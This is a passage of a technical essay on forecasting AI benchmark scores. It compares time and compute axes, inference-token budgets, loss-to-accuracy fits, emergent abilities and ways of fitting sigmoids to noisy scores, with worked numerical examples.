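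| None | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2× | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 4.5× | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10× | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

A forecast from a time trend doesn't change when compute growth changes, while a forecast from a compute curve fitted across years changes too much. A compute curve fitted to one model family forecasts scores that are too low in every row because it leaves out better algorithms. Pimpale and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods that forecast from compute within a single model family.

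The last column assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate however fast compute grew. That may overestimate algorithmic progress if compute growth slows, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new architecture might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. The curve would then steepen as well as shift.

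Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* tested several past advances on a small version of GPT-2, measuring how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without each one. It classes layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, as an advance that also helps at small scale. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress is equally fast at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this. If much of that progress depends on scale, the result of a compute slowdown would lie between the last two columns.

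### Why training compute is harder to use now

Most developers no longer publish how much compute they used to train their best models. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used only release dates to forecast scores on agent benchmarks, although they had tested both release dates and compute on older data.

Outside estimates of training compute can be consistently too high or too low. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a later clarification on Twitter that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

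If every compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the curve shifts sideways without changing slope. The forecast is still sound if the forecaster overestimates future compute by that factor too. Overestimating only the recent models' compute is worse because it changes the slope. Suppose compute really grows 4.5-fold a year for two years, but the forecaster puts the last model's compute at three times its true value. The fitted slope is then about 27% too low, and the forecaster greatly overestimates the compute needed for the next gain.

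Distilled models are hard to place on a compute axis even when their training compute is known. A distilled model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so its own training compute excludes much of the compute behind its abilities. Ho and colleagues excluded these models when they estimated algorithmic progress, and they raised the same concern about models trained on large amounts of AI-generated data.

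Reinforcement learning after pretraining (the first stage of training) weakens the link between scaled compute and ability. Scaled compute is based on pretraining loss, which Kaplan notes doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, gives two comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149.

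Ho and colleagues' scores show the same pattern, with GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1 at 2.28. With a k of 0.168, a gap of 0.51 would normally take about 20 times as much training compute. But a forecaster who plotted both models by scaled compute would put them at nearly the same point on the horizontal axis, so the plot would not explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from how long o1 reasons before it answers, which uses inference compute rather than training compute.

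### Compute spent while answering

Inference compute, the compute a model uses while working on a task, can serve as another horizontal axis because the same model can get very different scores with different amounts of it. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, counting what the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Scores also depend on the rest of the set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent software and 62.2% with the best public set-up, although the model's release date and training compute were the same in both cases.

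*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. Raw accuracy plotted against the logarithm of tokens is therefore roughly a straight line, which has to flatten before it reaches 100%. As an illustration, AISI says that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

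Results differ on other benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger inference compute budgets than usual. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
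| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 pp | 3.5 pp |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 pp | 2.8 pp |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 pp | 0.3 pp |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 pp | 0.03 pp |

Enlarging the budget barely changed TerminalBench scores because the usual budget was already close to the enlarged one. HealthBench is insensitive to the budget, since scores barely changed even when it was about 600 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems.

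The marking rules also raise these gains. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. In half the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. This feedback would not be available for questions with no known answer.

The size of a fixed token budget can also change the measured trend over time. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated 80% time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget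 and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A small token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. Newer models could have solved some of those tasks, but older models would have failed most of them anyway, so the limit understates newer models' ability more and makes progress look slower.

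At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or roughly six to eight months of progress at the pace measured with the smaller budget. A chart that mixed the two budgets could show this much apparent progress even with no new model.

For a trend over time, the safest scores to use are those measured with the same large budget for every model. If evaluators raise the budget over the years, the trend includes that increase, and a forecaster who extends it assumes that budgets will keep growing. Giving every model the same small budget also makes the scores comparable, but a forecast from them applies only to models working under that limit.

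Inference compute can partly replace training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the original model's performance. At that rate, raising the inference budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens improves performance about as much as training with 8.5 times the compute. This ratio varies between tasks and no longer holds once extra tokens stop helping, so a forecaster can't simply add the two kinds of compute together.

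### When compute is the better axis

Compute is clearly better than time for comparing models in one family. A developer may release a small, a medium and a large model on the same day, which puts all three at the same point on a time axis. If they share a training recipe, compute can explain most of the difference between their scores. Because their algorithms are the same, the curve relating score to compute doesn't shift from one model to the next.

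Training compute is the natural axis for forecasting the scores of a planned training run. The developer knows how much compute the run will use and can test the recipe on smaller models first, without needing to know how fast the rest of the industry is moving. Outsiders rarely know the run's compute or have results from the smaller models, so the date is usually more practical for them, as long as they expect compute and algorithms to keep improving at about their recent rates.

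Forecasters should model compute and algorithms separately when compute growth is likely to change, for example because of a chip shortage, a limit on training runs or an unusually large investment. If compute grew tenfold in one year and 4.5-fold in the next, Ho and colleagues' averages would imply capability gains of 0.68 units in the first year and 0.55 in the second. Extending the first year's trend in time would overestimate the second year's gain by about a quarter.

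Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the jump in capability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could be the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that can't be sustained. If so, a trend over time that starts just before Mythos would be too steep. Kaplan's figure doesn't settle this, because it covers most but not all of the 2026 Claude models. A reply to backslashN points out that Mythos could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

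## Forecasting a training run from compute, through loss, to accuracy

Before a large training run, a developer can train a scaling ladder, a series of much smaller models made with the same recipe, and extrapolate from their results. One open example is Delphi, whose models use between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of these models, reports that the team predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than training that model took.

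Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score near chance, even though the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly. At that scale, researchers can extrapolate loss but not accuracy, so many forecast the loss first and then convert it into a score.

### Two fitted curves

The two-stage method uses one curve for each step:

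loss = L∞ + A × F^(−α)

normalised score = σ(k × (L₀ − loss))

In the first formula, F is training compute, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α set how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it falls as compute grows. In the second, σ is the sigmoid, L₀ is the loss at which the score reaches 50%, and k is the steepness. The log-odds of the score are therefore linear in loss.

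The loss can be an average over general text or a measure closer to the benchmark, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For benchmarks with worked solutions, researchers often use bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts the text of a correct solution.

Suppose a developer has fitted L∞ = 0.40, α = 0.15, k = 30 and L₀ = 0.54, and the loss at 10²⁰ FLOP is 0.80. The last column shows the forecast score if the predicted loss is 2% too high or 2% too low.

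| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score | Score with a 2% error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.800 | 0.04% | 0.03% to 0.07% |
| 10²¹ | 0.683 | 1.3% | 0.9% to 2.0% |
| 10²² | 0.600 | 14% | 10% to 19% |
| 10²³ | 0.542 | 49% | 41% to 57% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.500 | 77% | 71% to 82% |

Between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, the loss falls by 0.117 and the score rises by about one percentage point. Between 10²² and 10²³, the loss falls half as much, but the score rises by 35 points.

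An error in loss grows in the same way, and it shifts the forecast most at a score of 50%, where the sigmoid is steepest. At 10²³ FLOP, where the forecast is 49%, a 2% error in loss moves it by 8 points, and a 5% error would move it to 30% or 68%.

The developer also needs some models on the rising part of the sigmoid. If the ladder in this example stopped at 10²⁰ FLOP, every score would be below 0.1%, and very different values of k and L₀ would fit equally well.

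Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems when they tested the method on Delphi in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They forecast scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from bits per byte on the solutions. When they fitted both curves to the smaller Delphi models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points.

They then added eleven stronger models from outside the ladder to fit the second curve. This gave a good sigmoid, but when they extrapolated from only the smallest Delphi models, the forecasts of bits per byte were too inaccurate. The largest model was close to the steepest part of the sigmoid, so small errors in bits per byte became large errors in accuracy. The team did forecast the final training loss to within 0.2%, but that is a different quantity. A developer training a model stronger than any available one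 would also have no suitable outside models to add.

### Are sudden abilities an effect of the scale?

Some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called these abilities emergent. If they really appear without warning, no one can predict them from the results of small models.

But a steady improvement can look sudden when measured by accuracy, as in Lewis's example of ten-step tasks. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the benchmark gives credit only for an exact match, and the model gets each token right independently with probability q. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then q¹⁰.

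| Chance per token | Expected correct tokens | Exact-match accuracy | Log-odds of accuracy | Expected successes in 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | −6.93 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% | −5.10 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% | −3.54 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% | −2.12 | 21 |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% | −0.62 | 70 |

Each row adds one correct token on average. Exact-match accuracy rises by half a percentage point in the first step and by 24 points in the last. In log-odds, the four increases are 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5, so the scores lie nearly on a straight line.

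But log-odds can't recover a trend that the test didn't measure. At 50% per token, a 200-question test would record no successes about 82% of the time, and log-odds are undefined for a score of zero. The developer would need far more questions or attempts, or a measure that gives partial credit.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergent abilities may be a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of their tests, in which they replaced accuracy with token edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On that measure, the models improved smoothly.

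They also found that most metrics in BIG-Bench showed no emergence. According to the survey, their definition was too strict, because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have counted as emergence.

Other studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had already tried partial-credit metrics on three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, and the jump remained in all three. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) evaluated training checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities given to all the options. Both measures are continuous, but they began to improve only when the training loss fell below a threshold.

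*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. On an addition task, the models' results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If some runs learn a skill and others don't, a forecaster may be able to predict the average over many runs but not the score of the one large run a developer can afford.

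*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) also gives a theoretical counterexample, a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A model with too few layers fails no matter how its answers are scored.

The ten-token example shows that a jump in exact-match accuracy is weak evidence of a jump in ability, but the replies show that a continuous measure won't always reveal an earlier trend. A developer can check whether the continuous measure is already improving across the small models. If it is flat, extrapolating it won't predict when the ability will appear.

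### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI avoided some of the distortion in its forecast for GPT-4 by using the logarithm of the pass rate, the probability that a model solves a problem in one attempt. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, explain that OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated the average log pass rate on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks, across a thousandfold increase in compute:

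average of −ln(pass rate) = A × F^(−α)

A logarithm is a natural choice when success requires many correct steps, because it turns the product of their probabilities into a sum. In the ten-token example, the logarithm of exact-match accuracy is ten times the logarithm of the chance of getting each token right.

The average log pass rate doesn't determine the benchmark score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average log pass rate as two problems at 30%, but the first pair gives a score of 50% and the second a score of 30%. A problem the model never solves has no log pass rate. OpenAI also noted that pass rates on individual problems can fall as models grow, even when the overall trend is smooth.

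Meta used the two-stage method for Llama 3 in 2024. It related training compute to the normalised negative log-likelihood of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, then converted this into accuracy with a sigmoid.

### Multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong options too

A larger model can give the correct option a higher probability than a smaller model does and still answer wrongly where the smaller one was right. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and three wrong options 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, with the rest going to text that is not an option, so it picks the correct one. A larger model gives the correct option 0.20 but the first wrong option 0.25, so it picks the wrong one. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is 0.69 lower, but its score on the question is 0 instead of 1.

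*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, measured how closely models' results on each question followed their training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions.

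They then divided the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the options, and the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Converting the result into a right or wrong answer weakened the relationship further. The Brier score is continuous, but using it did not restore the relationship. This limits the 2023 argument about metrics, because a smooth metric can still be hard to predict if it depends on how probability moves among the wrong options.

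These results are for individual questions, and some of the irregularities probably cancel out in a benchmark's average. But they suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well, or at least checking that the sigmoid from loss to accuracy has the same shape for small and large models.

### How often loss predicts accuracy

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. Accuracy followed a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

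A two-stage forecast would not necessarily fail on all of that 61% of tasks. Lourie and colleagues count sudden improvement as irregular even when it follows a sigmoid, because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. Some missing trends may also come from the choice of models. The question-answering benchmark BoolQ showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a clearer trend among models with a wider range of losses.

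More worryingly, Lourie and colleagues found that the relationship between loss and accuracy depends on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one dataset appeared better than models trained on another at the same loss. The order reversed when loss was measured on programming code instead of web text. The trend on CommonsenseQA was clean in one study but changed direction in another, partly because the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options.

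Loss predicts accuracy better when the models have similar training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained repeatedly on the same text and others on paraphrases of it. On each task, all the models fell on a single curve relating accuracy to loss. A developer who changes only model size and the amount of repetition or paraphrasing may therefore be able to use one curve per task, but that curve may not apply to another developer's models.

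Averaging the loss over all tokens also discards information. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at predicting common words and the other at predicting the important steps of a calculation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from token-level losses, and reports that the network outperforms logistic scaling laws by 44% on average across 66 tasks.

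### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues skip the loss and fit the normalised score Q to training compute:

−ln(Q) = A × F^(−α)

This is the Gompertz curve from the earlier comparison of scales, with the logarithm of compute in place of time. If a score rises from 20% to 40% when compute grows tenfold, the formula gives 59% after a second tenfold increase and 74% after a third. A straight line in log-odds gives 64% and 83%.

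The researchers ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, they fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times as large. They left out scores less than 5 percentage points above chance. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K.

They also compared the direct method with two-stage forecasts, using the negative log-likelihood as the intermediate quantity:

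| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Direct, power law for −ln(Q) | 1.5 pp |
| Direct, power law with a bend | 2.0 pp |
| Two-stage, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 pp |
| Two-stage, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 4.7 pp |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss that grow when the loss is converted into accuracy. Their choice of intermediate quantity mattered little, since several candidates each explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy within this one recipe.

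The comparison probably covers only five multiple-choice tests (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag) and leaves out the mathematics and coding tests, where small models are more likely to score near zero. The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but both direct methods' averages match their average errors on those five tests alone. The result is good evidence for a direct fit over a short distance when scores are already above chance.

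*Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) finds a smaller difference on GSM8K. It forecasts pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, from compute or from the likelihood of the reference solutions. The forecasts from compute were slightly less accurate than those from likelihood for small k and slightly more accurate for large k.

### Proxies closer to the task

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested a longer extrapolation in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training.

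They compared three predictors: a sigmoid in the logarithm of training steps (a stand-in for compute), an exponential function of loss on general web text, and a power law in a proxy metric. To calculate the proxy, they took a solution written by a person or a stronger model and measured how well the model being tested predicted each token. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the proxy was how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions.

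| Benchmark | Error with proxy | Error with loss | Error with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 pp | 9.4 pp | 10.5 pp |
| BoolQ | 3.7 pp | 11.1 pp | 3.4 pp |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 pp | 1.1 pp | 2.5 pp |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 pp | 7.8 pp | 1.8 pp |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 pp | 13.1 pp | 7.1 pp |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 pp | 0.1 pp | 3.6 pp |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 pp | 2.3 pp | 12.9 pp |
| MMLU | 0.1 pp | 3.6 pp | 5.8 pp |
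| OpenBookQA | 6.9 pp | 8.6 pp | 0.0 pp |
| PIQA | 2.9 pp | 2.5 pp | 6.8 pp |
| Average | 2.4 pp | 5.9 pp | 5.5 pp |

On HellaSwag, the direct sigmoid fitted the early checkpoints well but overshot the final accuracy by about 11 percentage points (an RMSE of 0.11), probably because the model's size stayed fixed. In Krajewski and colleagues' extended formula, −ln(Q) is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with more parameters and one that shrinks with more data. Training one model for longer reduces only the data term, so accuracy levels off below 100%, while the sigmoid in training steps keeps rising towards 100%. In their main test, parameters and data grew together, which suits a direct fit much better.

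The proxy had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, but it avoided the largest errors. Its advantage may be smaller in a real forecast, because the comparison appears to use the loss and the proxy measured at the final checkpoint, and a forecaster would have to predict both. In a separate test on six reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated proxies to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range over training. All of these pretraining results come from one model, and the researchers chose each benchmark's proxy from 80 candidates by testing them on early checkpoints.

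Van Adrichem and colleagues keep accuracy as the measure but make the benchmark easier, so that even weak models solve some problems. They give models part of a worked solution, or combine the models' token predictions with those of a stronger model that can see the solution. They then fit accuracy as a single sigmoid function of compute and the amount of help, with adjustable limits, and use it to forecast accuracy without help.

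Using only Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the team predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. But the team's forecast needed a suitable stronger model, and they averaged several random seeds at most of the compute levels. With only one seed at each level, the average error over different sets of training models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

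The help also has to reveal differences between weak models. If we just gave models the correct answer 30% of the time, every model with a true score of zero would score 30%, and we couldn't tell which was closer to solving the problems unaided.

### Which quantity to forecast

Fitting scores directly to compute is probably enough when several small models score at least 5 points above the floor, all the runs use the same recipe, and the large run uses no more than about ten times the small models' compute. Those scores already reflect how loss affects accuracy, so adding a loss forecast mainly adds another source of error.

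Fitting to models close in compute to the target does not guarantee an accurate forecast. On Delphi, a direct sigmoid's forecast was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the largest model's compute, because nearly all of them scored close to zero.

When the small models score close to zero or chance, the most useful intermediate quantity comes from the benchmark's own problems. It can be the likelihood the model assigns to a correct solution, how often its predicted tokens match that solution, or its accuracy when given partial help. For multiple-choice tests, the measure should also take the wrong options into account. Loss on general text is better for checking that a run is on course or comparing models trained on similar data.

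Whatever intermediate quantity the developer uses, they should put its full range of error through the second curve before quoting a score. If the range in the earlier example is 2% either way, the forecast score for 10²³ FLOP is 41% to 57%. If no comparable model has reached the rising part of the curve, k and L₀ are guesses, however precise the loss forecast is.

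## Fitting the curve: noise near the limits and plateaus the data cannot fix

After choosing the limits, the scale and the horizontal axis, the forecaster still has to fit a curve to the scores. Log-odds magnify random error near the floor and the ceiling, so a fit that ignores this follows the least reliable scores too closely. Early scores also contain very little information about where growth will stop, which is a problem if the fit has to estimate the plateau.

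### Sampling noise in log-odds

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have written, and a model would score slightly higher or lower on another sample. For n independent questions and a score of p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so:

standard error in log-odds ≈ 1/√(n × p × (1−p))

The table applies this to 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. The last column gives the weight each score should have in a log-odds fit if sampling is the only source of noise.

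| Score | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in log-odds | Weight relative to a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 97% | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

High scores are the least precise in log-odds, even though they are the most precise in percentages. Guessing makes low scores noisy in log-odds too. If guessing alone would score 25%, a score of 30% has a standard error of 0.70 log-odds units, compared with 0.16 if guessing would score zero.

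The formula is only approximate. All models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard selection lowers every score, and part of the error cancels out when the forecaster compares models. Repeated runs of a model on the same question also tend to give the same result, so eight runs on 198 questions give far less information than 1,584 independent results. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs on METR's tasks were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%.

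### Weights, likelihood and least squares

Suppose the frontier's log-odds rise by exactly 1 a year, starting from 0, and each year's best model answers 198 questions. The expected numbers of right answers in years 0 to 3 are 99, 145, 174 and 189. The first three models get exactly these results, but the fourth is lucky and gets 193, which is 97.5%. Four ways of fitting the same scores give these forecasts:

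| Fit | Yearly gain in log-odds | Score in year 4 | Years from the last score to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trend | 1.00 | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| Unweighted line in log-odds | 1.19 | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| Weighted line in log-odds | 1.07 | 98.6% | 1.3 |
| Binomial likelihood | 1.09 | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| Least squares on the percentages | 1.03 | 98.4% | 1.5 |

Four lucky answers make the unweighted line a fifth too steep. The weighted line reduces the problem by multiplying each squared error by n × p × (1−p). If the forecaster calculates the weights from observed scores, a lucky high score lowers its own weight and an unlucky one raises it, so it is better to take p from the fitted curve and repeat the fit.

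Binomial likelihood does this automatically by selecting the curve that makes the observed numbers of right and wrong answers most probable. Least squares on the percentages, which Ho and colleagues used for their capability scale, selects the sigmoid with the smallest squared errors in the scores. In log-odds terms, least squares gives a score of 97% about 1/74 of the weight of a score of 50%, while the binomial fit gives it about 1/9. Least squares did best in this example because the lucky score was at the top. If the lucky score had been in the middle, least squares would have done worse than the binomial fit.

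Binomial likelihood has its own weakness, a strong sensitivity to confident mistakes. If a curve gives a model a 95% chance of success and the model fails, the penalty is 3.0. At 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9, while the squared error rises only from 0.90 to 1.00.

METR fits time horizons by binomial likelihood, with less weight on tasks from large families of similar tasks. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

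METR tried several alternatives, including capping the chance of success at 99.5%, curves with thicker tails, and least-squares fitting. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model had the lowest error on held-out tasks. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information, so a forecaster with only four or five scores may do better using a slope estimated from similar benchmarks. Benchmark fits also suffer when the ceiling is set too high, because the best models keep missing questions that the curve predicts they will get right.

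Some models also land above or below the trend for reasons other than sampling noise, such as a developer's focus on coding, and adding questions would not remove this scatter. If it has a standard deviation of 0.3 log-odds units, the total error is 0.33 at a score of 50% and 0.51 at 97%. The higher score should then get about two fifths of the weight of the lower one, rather than the ninth implied by sampling error alone. A purely binomial fit ignores the scatter, so it gives too much weight to scores in the middle and produces intervals that are too narrow.

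### Scores of exactly 0% or 100%

A perfect score has no finite log-odds. A common correction adds half a right answer and half a wrong one, which turns 198 out of 198 into ln(198.5/0.5), or 5.98. Adding one of each gives 5.29, and replacing 100% with 99.9% gives 6.91. The choice of correction is arbitrary, and it can shift the forecast considerably when the line is fitted without weights.

A binomial likelihood can handle perfect scores without correction. A model whose true log-odds are 4 has about a 3% chance of getting all 198 questions right. The chance is 26% at log-odds of 5, 61% at 6 and 94% at 8. Under this likelihood, a perfect score is therefore good evidence that the log-odds are above 4, but it sets no upper limit. Leaving out perfect scores would bias the trend downwards because it removes the best results.

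The same approach works for scores below the floor or above the ceiling. The forecaster fits the raw counts to floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(a + bt), where σ is the sigmoid and t is time. A score of 24% on a four-option test is then ordinary sampling noise for a model near the 25% floor.

### Converting a forecast back into a percentage

Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's log-odds are equally likely to be 1 or 5. The average log-odds is 3, which converts to a score of 95%. But the two possible scores are 73% and 99%, which average 86%. The two figures differ because the sigmoid flattens near the top, so falling from 3 to 1 lowers the score much more than rising from 3 to 5 raises it.

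If the forecast distribution is normal in log-odds, converting its centre back to accuracy gives the median score. For example, a forecast of 2.2 with a standard deviation of 1 has a median of 90%, a mean of about 87% and a 90% interval from 63% to 98%. When the median is below 50%, the mean is higher than the median.

The median is the better choice if the forecaster is judged by the average size of the misses, and the mean is better if large misses count more heavily, as in RMSE. To get the mean, the forecaster draws many values in log-odds, converts each one to accuracy and averages the results. Similarly, to estimate the chance of success on a task of a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average the chance over the possible difficulties instead of calculating it at the average difficulty.

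### Which scores to include

A fit to all models has more data than a fit to record scores, but it estimates the trend in the average release rather than in the record. If developers release many small, cheap models in one year, the average score may stop rising while the record keeps rising. For a forecast of the record, the other models are mainly useful for estimating the benchmark's slope.

Record scores are biased upward because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If five models would each score 90% in the long run and their errors on 198 questions are independent, the best will score about 92.5% on average. With ten models, it will score about 93.3%. The record can therefore rise just because more developers submit models. Testing the models on the same questions makes the effect smaller, and retesting the record-holder on new questions would remove most of it.

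A line fitted to scores on the days when models set records keeps rising between releases, while the record itself stays flat. If a new record comes every four months and the trend is 20 percentage points a year, the record is on average about 3 points below the line. A forecast for a fixed date, such as 31 December, should allow for this gap. Several versions of one model released within weeks tend to share the same errors, so they should not count as separate evidence about the trend.

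The starting date can change the forecast more than any of these adjustments. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 293 minutes would become 49 hours after a year of tenfold growth, or 15 hours after a year of threefold growth.

Finally, all the scores should come from the same version of the test and the same fitting method. METR's original suite had 170 tasks, and the current version has 228, with more long ones. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. If a forecaster added a corrected score to an uncorrected series, the latest gain would look up to a fifth too small. Forecasters should use only figures that METR has recalculated for every model.

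### When the fit chooses its own ceiling

A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can estimate it when fitting the curve, but a low and a high ceiling may fit early scores almost equally well. The table shows two sigmoids, with ceilings of 100% and 50%.

| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 32.5% |
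| 5 | 56.2% | 40.8% |
| 6 | 73.1% | 45.7% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 49.2% |

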